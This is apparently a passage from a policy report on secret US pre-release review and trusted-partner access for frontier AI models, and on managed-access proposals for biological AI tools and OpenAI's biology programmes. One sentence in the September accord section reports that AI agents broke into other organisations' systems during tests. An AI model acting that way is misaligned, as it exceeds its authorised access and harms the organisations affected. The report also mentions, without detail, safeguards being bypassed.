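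Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit group later filed in a lawsuit over the government's rules. The company suspended access for all customers, including Americans, because cutting off only foreigners was too difficult. Protect Democracy says the government had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model.

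At first, Anthropic could restore access to Mythos 5 only for "trusted partners" that government agencies had designated. The agencies did not publish the partners' names or explain why they had chosen them. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.

### OpenAI's approved customers

On 26 June, before those controls ended, OpenAI also limited a release, making GPT-5.6 Sol available to roughly 20 customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI didn't name the customers and said the government had asked for the restriction. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken to Lutnick about the release two days earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

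OpenAI judged that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it didn't cross the company's risk threshold. The company acknowledged that the model could pose unforeseen risks, especially if combined with other tools. It accepted the restriction as a temporary step but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. OpenAI released the model to the public in July.

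The restriction on early access continued after the release. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, published in July, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, which had drawn up their own partner lists for programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak, would now need the government to approve them.

### What is known of the August framework

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. Public information about the framework's contents comes mostly from people who attended a White House briefing for companies on 4 August and described it to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. During the 30-day review, the developer's staff would have limited access to the model, which would be kept in a high-security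 environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several offices would take part in the review. The officials asked companies to submit versions close to the planned release, which makes sense because tests of an early version may reveal little about the finished product.

The framework reportedly excludes open models, and it explicitly does not restrict them after release. This fits the limits of a voluntary American scheme. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy on two Chinese open models: "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." But American companies publish open models too, and the government could ask them for a preview. A review of those models can lead to control only in the weeks before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The reported definition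 therefore leaves out the models for which a preview would be most useful.

There is no public application form for partner status. Under the order, developers and officials choose partners together. A description of the government's records, which emerged from the lawsuit in October, explains part of the procedure. Developers send confidential lists of their customers to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. The partners come from those lists, and officials tell each developer in writing which organisations they have cleared. An organisation that isn't a customer of the developer seems unable to become a partner. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports strong demand for places among American companies and little understanding of how the programme works.

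The public doesn't know the criteria, the names of the partners, or what partners must do to keep the model secure. The administration hasn't published an appeals procedure. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it wasn't even clear whether foreign governments could become partners. The European Union declined to comment on the framework, and Britain didn't respond.

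The secrecy has affected some companies more than others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). At the August briefing, companies could read the final version but not scan or photograph it, so even they have been working largely from memory (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Smaller developers and makers of open models were mostly absent (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). Semafor reported that some people in the industry worried that firms without a briefing might stay out of the voluntary review because they knew too little about it. If they do, the government will learn less about new models, which will also harm safety.

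### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. It also asked for the names of participants, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the scheme. On 1 September it sued four agencies for failing to respond. It argued that the records would lose their value within weeks, because each new model brings new access decisions under rules the public cannot see.

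The group's supporters include companies that depend on these models. Rothrock (2026), who founded a firm that builds AI litigation software for lawyers, backed the request in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*. Protect Democracy points out that such a company can't know whether a competitor already has a better model, and that a customer can't know whether its supplier has one.

Outside the court, more than two dozen organisations also wrote to the White House in September to ask it to publish its AI framework, Semafor reported. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include Public Citizen, a left-leaning consumer group, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, two groups that rarely agree on regulation.

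The two sides in the lawsuit reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on 30 October the government refused to release the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, gives the fullest account of the refusal and describes the index the government had to provide. The government found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page.

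One of the records is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies about which partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. They date from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release, to 17 September. Officials were therefore clearing partners for more than a month before they had a finished framework.

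The government claims several exemptions from disclosure. It applies the one for confidential business information to the partner lists because they derive from companies' customer lists. It also claims the national security exemption for both the framework and the lists, saying that disclosure could do "grave damage". That exemption covers only properly classified information. In August a White House official defended the decision not to publish by saying that the government didn't have to "broadcast" everything that was unclassified, which suggests that the framework wasn't classified then. An agency can sometimes classify a document after someone requests it, so the two positions may be compatible, but the government will have to explain the change if the case continues. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the exemptions by 6 November.

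### Whether participation is voluntary

The administration says that developers take part voluntarily and decide when to release a model. The order supports this, since it states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for AI models. A White House official told CNBC, as quoted by The Next Web, that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) goes too far in claiming that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order gives officials no formal veto, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone within weeks of the limited launch.

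But a developer considering refusal has to take the June directive into account. Anthropic had lost two models within ninety minutes, and OpenAI agreed to its restriction two weeks later, while the controls on those models were still in place. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime", more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. His description is fair for the largest American developers, which have contracts and export permissions to lose, but perhaps not for a small company that the government has never invited to a meeting.

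The arrangement is also voluntary only for the developer. Once a developer accepts the arrangement, its customers need clearance from officials to use the model early, and the customers that officials exclude never agreed to it. Whether the developer could have refused therefore makes little difference to impartial access.

### Nationality and unpublished criteria

The directive of 12 June refused people access solely because of their nationality. Nationality is some evidence of risk, since a hostile government may be able to force its citizens to hand over what they know, and American police can more easily arrest somebody in Ohio than in Russia. But the directive covered a Canadian engineer working on safeguards in Anthropic's offices, but not an American criminal with a paid account. It was also poorly suited to the stated worry about a jailbreak, which works just as well when an American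 uses it.

The ban would have protected little if foreigners could get the same help elsewhere. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the government's action had a factual basis. His claim is hard to verify, but a broad group of security experts criticised the action, and some technology and security executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls and assess such risks openly.

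Since 30 June no published rule has barred foreigners from these models. It is not known whether officials consider nationality when they clear trusted partners, and almost nothing else is known about how they choose. An applicant can't tell what evidence would help, and it can't correct a mistake in its file if it doesn't know the file exists. The company programmes also have weak appeals processes, but applicants for Anthropic's Red Team Access can at least read the requirements and reapply.

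The known procedure also requires participants to have ties to the provider. A hospital that buys security services from a local firm and has no contract with OpenAI won't appear on OpenAI's customer list, however good its security is. This seems inconsistent with the order's promise to help rural hospitals. The administration may be helping them in some other way, but the partner programme as described would favour companies that already buy a lot of AI.

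Secret criteria would also make it easy to punish a company for political reasons. Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told PBS that the order was "a step in the right direction" but warned that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is clashing with, such as Anthropic. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic had sued. This history doesn't prove that the directive to Anthropic was retaliation. OpenAI also faced a restriction despite having no comparable dispute, which suggests that officials were worried about what the models could do. But OpenAI received a request after negotiations, while Anthropic received a directive with a ninety-minute deadline. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether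 this difference was due to the models or to the companies' relations with the White House.

### The case for secrecy and speed

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If it published its tests of hacking ability, a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold, much as developers already tune models to public tests. Attackers would learn which abilities worried the government most. Thieves could use a list of partners to find organisations that held an unreleased model that could write attacks, and some of those organisations would be easier to break into than OpenAI.

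Speed also matters because these models are dual-use (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If a newly discovered jailbreak did give a hostile state access to one, a month-long hearing would come too late. The preview has a similar justification, since it gives the government time to find weaknesses in its own networks before others can use the model to look for them.

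These reasons support secrecy about the tests, and perhaps about the partners' names, but not about the criteria for becoming a partner. Protect Democracy has said that it isn't asking for the classified tests or thresholds. Publishing the criteria would help attackers no more than OpenAI and Anthropic already do by publishing theirs. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune (2026) that the decision to keep the framework private was "baffling", and objected in particular to rules that are both secret and voluntary. Outsiders can't check whether a company is following such rules, and the company has no legal duty to follow them.

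The need for speed justifies acting before a review, but not skipping the review. The Commerce Department could suspend a model immediately, then be required to give its reasons to someone outside the department within days. The controls on Anthropic's models instead ended through negotiation.

The length of the preview also seems to be partly a result of bargaining. A draft of the order in May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. RUSI asks whether 30 days is the minimum needed to review hacking ability or just what the parties could agree on. A month is a substantial delay for other defenders, given Raschka's estimate that the leading open model was only about three months behind the closed ones.

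Secrecy also keeps outsiders from catching the government's mistakes, so officials' competence matters more than it would in an open process, and there are grounds for concern about it. CISA, the cybersecurity agency that shares responsibility for the classified tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this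 could bring the centre more influence and money, but it would also make the testers less independent of the people who clear the partners.

### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

RUSI's commentary, published before the August framework, accepts that some models need restricted access. But it objects that a few people in Washington and Silicon Valley now decide access as a matter of national security, without public debate.

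RUSI uses "fragmentation" to mean that every developer and government sets its own tiers, with no shared criteria and no recourse for people excluded from a tier. Terms also lack agreed meanings, so a "trusted partner" could be a company that may run a few prompts or one that may test the model without safeguards. The partner programme has since put one government office in charge of clearing several developers' customers, which should make decisions more consistent. But because the framework is secret, no other country or developer can copy it, and applicants can't tell whether officials treat OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers alike. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand access to models, but under powers set out in a published law.

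Exclusion falls mainly on other countries. In June foreign customers, even those in allied countries, learned that the US government could cut them off overnight. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in Évian that month. According to RUSI they didn't discuss the directive, and the summit produced little except news that the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to grade flaws in AI models. The European Commission had just announced a package of measures for technological sovereignty, and a group of British companies including the arms maker BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. RUSI expects poorer countries to turn to open models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America.

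RUSI is right that the cut-off gave these efforts a better argument, but the evidence that it caused them is weak. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, one of RUSI's examples, in February, four months before the directive, and a European package of laws takes much longer than a few weeks to prepare. The restrictions also didn't shut out every other country for long, since Anthropic was extending Glasswing abroad at the time and the Commerce Department lifted its controls within three weeks. They did more damage to trust than to access. A Danish electricity company deciding whether to build its defences around an American model now has to allow for losing it without notice. That makes a weaker model it can run on its own machines more attractive.

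RUSI considers capture the most serious of the three. It is worried about the government shaping what the companies sell, rather than the more commonly discussed risk of companies gaining control over their regulator. Each developer negotiates alone, so a company that the government has just labelled a security risk cannot realistically refuse a request for early access. A public standard wouldn't remove the pressure, but a developer could cite it when officials asked for more than it required.

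Details that came out in August and October strengthen this charge, because the government now receives developers' customer lists and decides which customers get a new model first. The usual kind of capture may be happening too. The three developers that commented on the draft helped write rules that their smaller competitors can't read, and a place on the partner list is valuable enough to give customers a reason to stay with a developer whose lists the government approves. RUSI proposes a modest remedy that would address both problems. Governments and developers would first publish what triggers a review and what a trusted partner has to show, and leave formal standards, which take years, until later.

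### The September accord and its audits

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on how the companies control their models. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The White House set dates for some of the commitments after meeting the signatories on 3 December, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported.

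By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will check that its models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

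This is more outside checking than the August framework is known to require, although the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the White House hasn't said whether the auditors will publish anything. The audits concern how models behave. None of the announced milestones covers how a company compiles the customer list it sends the government, or how officials decide whom to clear. An auditor could check how the list is compiled without seeing anything classified, for example by comparing the customers on it with those that asked for early access and were left off. Under the commitments announced so far, a hospital left off the list couldn't complain to the auditor or the board committee.

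## Managed access to biological AI tools

Biosecurity researchers have published criteria for deciding who may use a dangerous AI model, while the White House keeps its rules of this kind secret. Two proposals from 2026 explain how to check users of biological AI tools, and a third would control the data that developers train such tools on. OpenAI already gives vetted biologists fuller answers than it gives the public, under rules that partly resemble these proposals but sometimes fall short of them.

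### What the tools do

Biological AI tools are models trained on biological data, such as protein and gene sequences, to make predictions or designs. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the shape of a protein, which helps researchers look for drugs that bind to it. Other tools propose new proteins or estimate how a mutation will change a virus. These tools typically return a sequence, a structure or a score, whereas a chatbot can explain an experiment to a beginner. Someone still needs a laboratory, and the skill to work in it, to put the result to use.

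Many of the tools pose little danger, but some are dual-use. A tool that vaccine developers use to find out how deadly or contagious a new virus is could also help someone design a more harmful variant.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that blocking dangerous requests and answering the rest, as chatbot providers do, works badly in biology. Users can get round keyword filters. Software can compare a design with known pathogens, but a novel one won't match any of them, and nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence whether it will be harmful. A tool's host has more evidence for judging a request if it also knows who the user is and what they are working on.

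*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) lists several access checks that biologists already tolerate. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3 on Google DeepMind's servers, but only academics and other non-commercial users can download the weights. That rule is a poor guide to risk, since a university that qualifies may have worse security than a drug company that doesn't.

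### The NTI framework

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, after interviewing tool developers, funders and biosecurity experts. They propose checks in proportion to a tool's risk. A developer first uses a list of scenarios for eight types of tool to work out how someone might misuse its own. Three features can raise the risk level: training on new experimental data, the ability to produce working designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many kinds of organism. The developer then assigns the tool one of four risk levels, which determines who may have access to it.

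| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the host's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of protein or gene sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus that doctors use in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
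| 4, high | Trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

From level 2 up, hosting a tool lowers the required check by one step, because the host keeps control of the model. Hosting also helps biologists who can't program or don't have a computer powerful enough to run a downloaded model, so Carter and Butchello argue that a well-designed hosted tool can reach more people than an open one.

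The checks build on each other. To establish that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the host confirms an email address or phone number and looks for a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. If the user must also have a reason for access, the host verifies their identity more thoroughly, through a call or an official ID, and looks for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications or a relevant employer. It also asks them to complete training on preventing misuse, if a course exists. If access is for a specific project, the host checks the plans against a grant, evidence of institutional support or confirmation from a colleague who knows the work. Companies that make synthetic DNA do more checks when a customer orders a sequence resembling a pathogen's, and often ask for a biosafety officer's signature.

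All of this is easier for people at established universities. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. They mainly propose accepting several kinds of evidence. A researcher without a well-known employer can cite membership of a relevant group or conferences they have attended, and can give a reasonable explanation if the usual evidence is missing. A host can check the website of an institution it doesn't recognise.

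Some interviewees wanted more than this. One wanted a person, rather than software, to judge the evidence, and another wanted free or cheap access for every legitimate user. The formal recommendations, which are vaguer, are that platforms apply transparent and defensible criteria consistently and that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly.

A virologist at a two-year-old non-profit laboratory in Kampala, for example, could use a level 4 tool on a host's servers after a video call and a reasonable account of her work. To download it, she would need a grant, her institution's backing or a colleague to confirm the project, and her own explanation is not a suggested alternative. The framework is therefore equitable mainly because of hosted access.

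A drawback of flexible criteria is that a reviewer who is allowed to accept any reasonable explanation will probably find some people's explanations more reasonable than others'. Carter and Butchello accept that decisions will depend on good-faith judgement, but they don't describe how an applicant could appeal a bad decision.

Carter and Butchello's rules on downloading also look too loose at level 4. They want scientists to be able to inspect a full model, since peer review and replication often depend on it. They would use a licence to stop users from passing the model on, but a licence doesn't prevent theft. They also mention letting approved users work with the weights inside a protected system that blocks copying, which should be the rule for the most dangerous tools.

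Academic teams with little money and high staff turnover may also struggle to keep checking users for years. A shared platform could do this for many tools at once, and CEPI, the epidemic vaccine coalition, has committed to one for its own tools. Interviewees warned that such platforms would be expensive to run, and thought that one run by the US government might be difficult for some foreign scientists to use. One interviewee said scientists might not want to identify themselves if they feared that their research interests could cost them funding or expose them to intimidation.

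### Know Your Scientist

Feldman and colleagues would leave much of the checking of users to universities, companies and other research institutions, which already vet their employees. They borrow the idea from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify customers' identities and watch for signs of money laundering. Their scheme has three tiers of checks, all of which apply to every user, rather than three levels of access.

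In Tier I, researchers apply through their institution, which confirms who they are and what they want the tool for, checks that they aren't on a government exclusion list, and vouches for them. The host decides which institutions to trust and can demand more of them for more dangerous tools. It might consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee, does federally funded research under established oversight, and has followed the rules in the past.

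In Tier II, software compares each design the tool produces with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If a design looks worrying and doesn't fit the user's declared purpose, the host can freeze it until someone reviews it. A researcher working on a flu vaccine might trigger an alert by generating a protein similar to one in flu, and the reviewer would let the work continue. If the user had claimed to be studying mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy, the reviewer would investigate further.

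Tier III covers each user's behaviour over time. One strange design may mean nothing, but a series of them, or a pattern of use that doesn't match the declared research, would eventually prompt a review. Feldman and colleagues want a person to decide whether to suspend a user.

A host could cut off all of an institution's researchers if the institution repeatedly vouched for people who caused problems, or if it failed to deal with misconduct. Hosts would also share lists of the people and institutions they had banned, so that those banned could not switch to another company's tool. Feldman and colleagues expect an institution that lost the trust of the major hosts to lose practically all access to biological AI.

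The threat gives institutions a good reason to check people properly, but also a reason to turn away anyone unusual. A university that sponsors an outsider, such as an independent researcher, gains little and has to answer for whatever that person does. Banks have faced the same incentive under money-laundering rules, and some have closed the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as charities working in war zones, rather than pay to check them. Feldman and colleagues would even treat an institution's refusal to sponsor somebody as a sign of risk, though a busy administrator might refuse just to avoid the paperwork.

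Cutting off a whole university also punishes hundreds of biologists who had nothing to do with the misuse. It would be fairer to penalise an institution for skipping its checks than for being deceived after doing them properly. While it investigates, the host could also suspend only the department involved.

Some of the proposed criteria conflict with impartial access. Feldman and colleagues let a host treat an existing relationship with an institution as a reason to trust it, which rewards ties to the provider. Accreditation by an outside body, which many hospitals already go through, would be a fairer reason. The exclusion lists they name all come from the US government, so a foreign scientist's access could depend on American foreign policy. The lists are at least clear, so a host that relied on them could tell an applicant exactly why it had refused access.

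Feldman and colleagues leave review times and appeals to each host, on the grounds that hosts face different threats and have different resources. This makes sense for a host's own decisions but not for a shared blacklist. If one host bans a researcher by mistake and others copy the ban, the hosts need a common way to correct it.

Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme does nothing about open models, that a hostile state could set up a front institution, and that a real employee could misuse a tool slowly enough to escape notice. Their precedent is the Federal Select Agent Program, which governs American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins. Those laboratories control access day to day, but the Justice Department also assesses the individuals. Feldman and colleagues suggest similar government vetting only for the riskiest AI models. For other models, the institution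 would be the main judge of its own people, and the virologist in Kampala could not apply unless the host trusted her laboratory or another institution agreed to sponsor her.

### Controlling the training data

Checks on users stop working once someone publishes the model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes intervening earlier, by restricting the data from which a model could learn to design dangerous viruses.

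They have some evidence that this would make a difference. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, and Evo 2, a genome model, excluded certain virus data from training, and both models did worse on tasks involving viruses as a result. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. It got better at predicting their sequences and which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity. The experiment supports the case for controlling data at the source, because leaving data out of one open model achieves little if others can put it back.

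Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from the data. The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
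| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and limits on volume |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause pandemics among animals | Accredited identity, hardware security keys, hidden marks to trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use, work inside a secure environment |
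| BDL-4 | Changes that make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Advance screening, stricter monitoring inside a secure environment |

At the top two levels, researchers would use a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and would get the results only after a check. Researchers in England already analyse health records this way through the OpenSAFELY platform, but training a large AI model takes far more computing power than most such platforms have.

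The proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues would give scientists unusually good recourse. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, a local or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would handle the most worrying experiments itself. A scientist who disagreed with a decision could appeal to an independent body, which none of the company or government programmes for cyber defenders is known to offer.

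Bloomfield and colleagues wrote these rules in response to the shortcomings of existing ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has committees that decide who may use people's genetic data. These committees can take months to decide, scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible. Many American research rules also apply only to scientists with government grants, whereas the board's rules would cover private companies too. During a serious outbreak, the government would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen involved so researchers everywhere could respond quickly.

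Controls on data have considerable support among scientists. Bloomfield and colleagues report that more than 100 researchers endorsed them at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the risks of genetic engineering. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) also mentions that more than 100 scientists called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used to train AI.

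The proposal covers only new data, so anyone can still train a model on already published virus sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most dangerous abilities require experimental data on what each mutation does, but some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from large amounts of ordinary sequence data, the upper levels would restrict the wrong data, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise those levels. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, or researchers could get the data there.

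If controlling data worked, it could be fairer to most researchers than controlling tools. Developers could publish more models openly, with less fear that someone would retrain them on dangerous data, and students anywhere could use them without applying for access. The burden would fall mostly on people who study dangerous viruses, and it could be heavy for a small virology laboratory. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want Congress to pay for building a secure platform, although users might then pay fees to keep it running.

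### OpenAI's biology programmes

OpenAI faces a slightly different problem, because its general models are now good at biology and millions of people use them. By June 2026 it had a programme for researchers whose legitimate work triggered its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the programme was for selected institutions that had service agreements with the company, which excluded any institution without a commercial tie to OpenAI. Eligible institutions had to ask their account representative for an application.

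Organisations can also apply for access to OpenAI's mainline models through an online form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, even if they have no OpenAI account. OpenAI asks applicants about their identity, their research and their defences against misuse by their own staff, including ways to report misconduct, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who monitors use of the programme. An approved organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access.

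The terms make the organisation responsible for its users. If a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms, the organisation must cover OpenAI's costs, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to do so. OpenAI can also suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund. A large drug company has lawyers and insurance to handle these risks, but a small institute might reasonably decide not to sign.

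For more advanced work, OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a family of life sciences models. It launched in April 2026 for business customers in the United States only, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. The first users included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna. Eligible organisations elsewhere could apply from September.

The newest version, GPT-Rosalind-6, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, which ordinary subscribers can use. Infobae reports in *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) that OpenAI did no extra training and changed only which questions the model answers and who may ask them. In a test of knowledge relevant to biological risks, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right. Since the weights are identical,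 the refusals probably explain most of the difference in scores. Anyone who bypassed Astra's safeguards would therefore have much of what the approved laboratories have, without passing a check.

The previous version of GPT-Rosalind refused only 1.8% of the questions, so approved users are now refused more often. This fits Toh and Jain's principle that access should narrow as capability rises. OpenAI rates the new version's biological and chemical capability as high, one level below critical.

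The table summarises what applicants have to show and what stays blocked or forbidden after approval.

| Programme | Who may apply | What applicants must show | What stays blocked or forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special access (June 2026) | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Biosafety and security controls, a suitable use | Answers linked to weapons or other acute risks |
| Trusted access for biology | Organisations | Identity, affiliation and authority to apply, research that fits the institution's mission, controls on their own staff | Any use outside the approved application |
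| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with a business agreement, with separate routes for US university laboratories and for governments | A legitimate life-science mission, a credible use, good governance, control over who uses the model | Help with making biological weapons, access for outsiders, use in products for customers |

OpenAI's help page for applicants, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, describes two tiers of approval. The Discovery tier is for everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and gives access to the older model with tighter safeguards and closer monitoring. The Research tier is for frontier biology, includes the newest model and requires a further review. Organisations in either tier may use the model only for internal work. This prevents them from passing the capability on, but also from building a safe, simple service on GPT-Rosalind for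 laboratories too small to apply themselves.

According to Infobae, customers must also have a qualified person review the model's output before using it for an experiment, a publication or an important decision. None of the biological proposals emphasizes this review as much, although it protects against honest mistakes as well as misuse.

Access to GPT-Rosalind has become more impartial about nationality but not more equitable. An organisation outside the United States can now use the model if it qualifies and pays. But only laboratories at American universities can apply to the Rosalind Academic Plan, which gives them up to 30 free seats for up to 12 months, as the Russian-language article *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026) reported. A university laboratory in Nairobi could pass the same safety checks and still be unable to afford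 the model.

OpenAI makes an exception for work on pandemic defences. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments* reports that OpenAI covers the cost for approved developers in its Rosalind Biodefense programme, and that academic, non-profit and small or medium-sized teams can apply. The programme also has a government track for selected partners from the US government and its allies (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*), although health ministries in other countries have as much need to detect an outbreak early.

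OpenAI uses a much simpler rule for its general models. In November it offered 50,000 free ChatGPT grants to eligible researchers worldwide, first come, first served, according to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. The rule involves hardly any vetting, which is reasonable for a product that the public can already buy.

OpenAI's biology programmes come closest to the approach in Know Your Scientist, since they admit organisations and make them responsible for their members. They are less flexible than the NTI framework because OpenAI lists the qualities it looks for but not the alternative evidence that a little-known institute could offer, and an independent researcher can't apply alone. An applicant refused access to GPT-Rosalind can follow the instructions in the decision notice or contact the support desk, but the help page mentions no appeal to anyone outside the company.

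### Wrongful refusals: an invented example

Every check on users sometimes gives the wrong result, mostly for people the host doesn't recognise. This example uses invented numbers to show how large the imbalance can be.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a hosted biological tool, and the host checks each applicant. Ten of them mean harm, and the check stops eight. Of the 9,990 honest applicants, 8,000 work at institutions the host knows, and the host wrongly refuses 2% of these, or 160 people. The other 1,990 work alone or at institutions the host doesn't know, and it wrongly refuses 30% of them, or 597 people. This second group makes up a fifth of the honest applicants and receives 79% of the wrongful refusals.

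The host could truthfully say that it admitted more than 92% of honest applicants, and nobody would see the problem unless it published separate figures for the two groups. It also refused 765 people to stop eight, so about 99% of the people it turned away were honest. The check may still be worth having, because eight people with a dangerous tool could do enormous damage, but there is a strong case for reviewing the refusals. At two hours per review, one person could review all 765 in about nine months.

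A regional organization that vouches for applicants could also help, such as an association of African research institutes whose staff can visit a laboratory or telephone its director. Suppose this cuts the rate of wrongful refusals among the 1,990 from 30% to 10%. The group would still account for 55% of wrongful refusals, but the host would wrongly refuse 199 of its members instead of 597.

Suppose the voucher also lets in one more harmful applicant, so that three get through instead of two. Whether admitting 398 honest researchers justifies this risk depends mainly on the tool. With a tool at NTI's level 2, the extra person probably gains little, and the voucher is clearly worthwhile. At level 4 it might not be. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that the person would use the tool to cause an epidemic that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths. To offset that,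 the 398 researchers would each have to save a quarter of a life on average, through work they couldn't have done without the tool. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the expected toll would be a tenth of a death, and excluding the researchers would be hard to defend. Nobody can estimate that chance with any confidence, which is a reason to be more careful with level 4 tools than with the rest.

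The host could accept the voucher's word for the less dangerous tools and add its own interview at level 4. It could also spend more on monitoring. If monitoring caught half of the harmful users before they got anything useful, an average of 1.5 of the three admitted would succeed, compared with two under the original check without monitoring. The 398 honest researchers would still have access.

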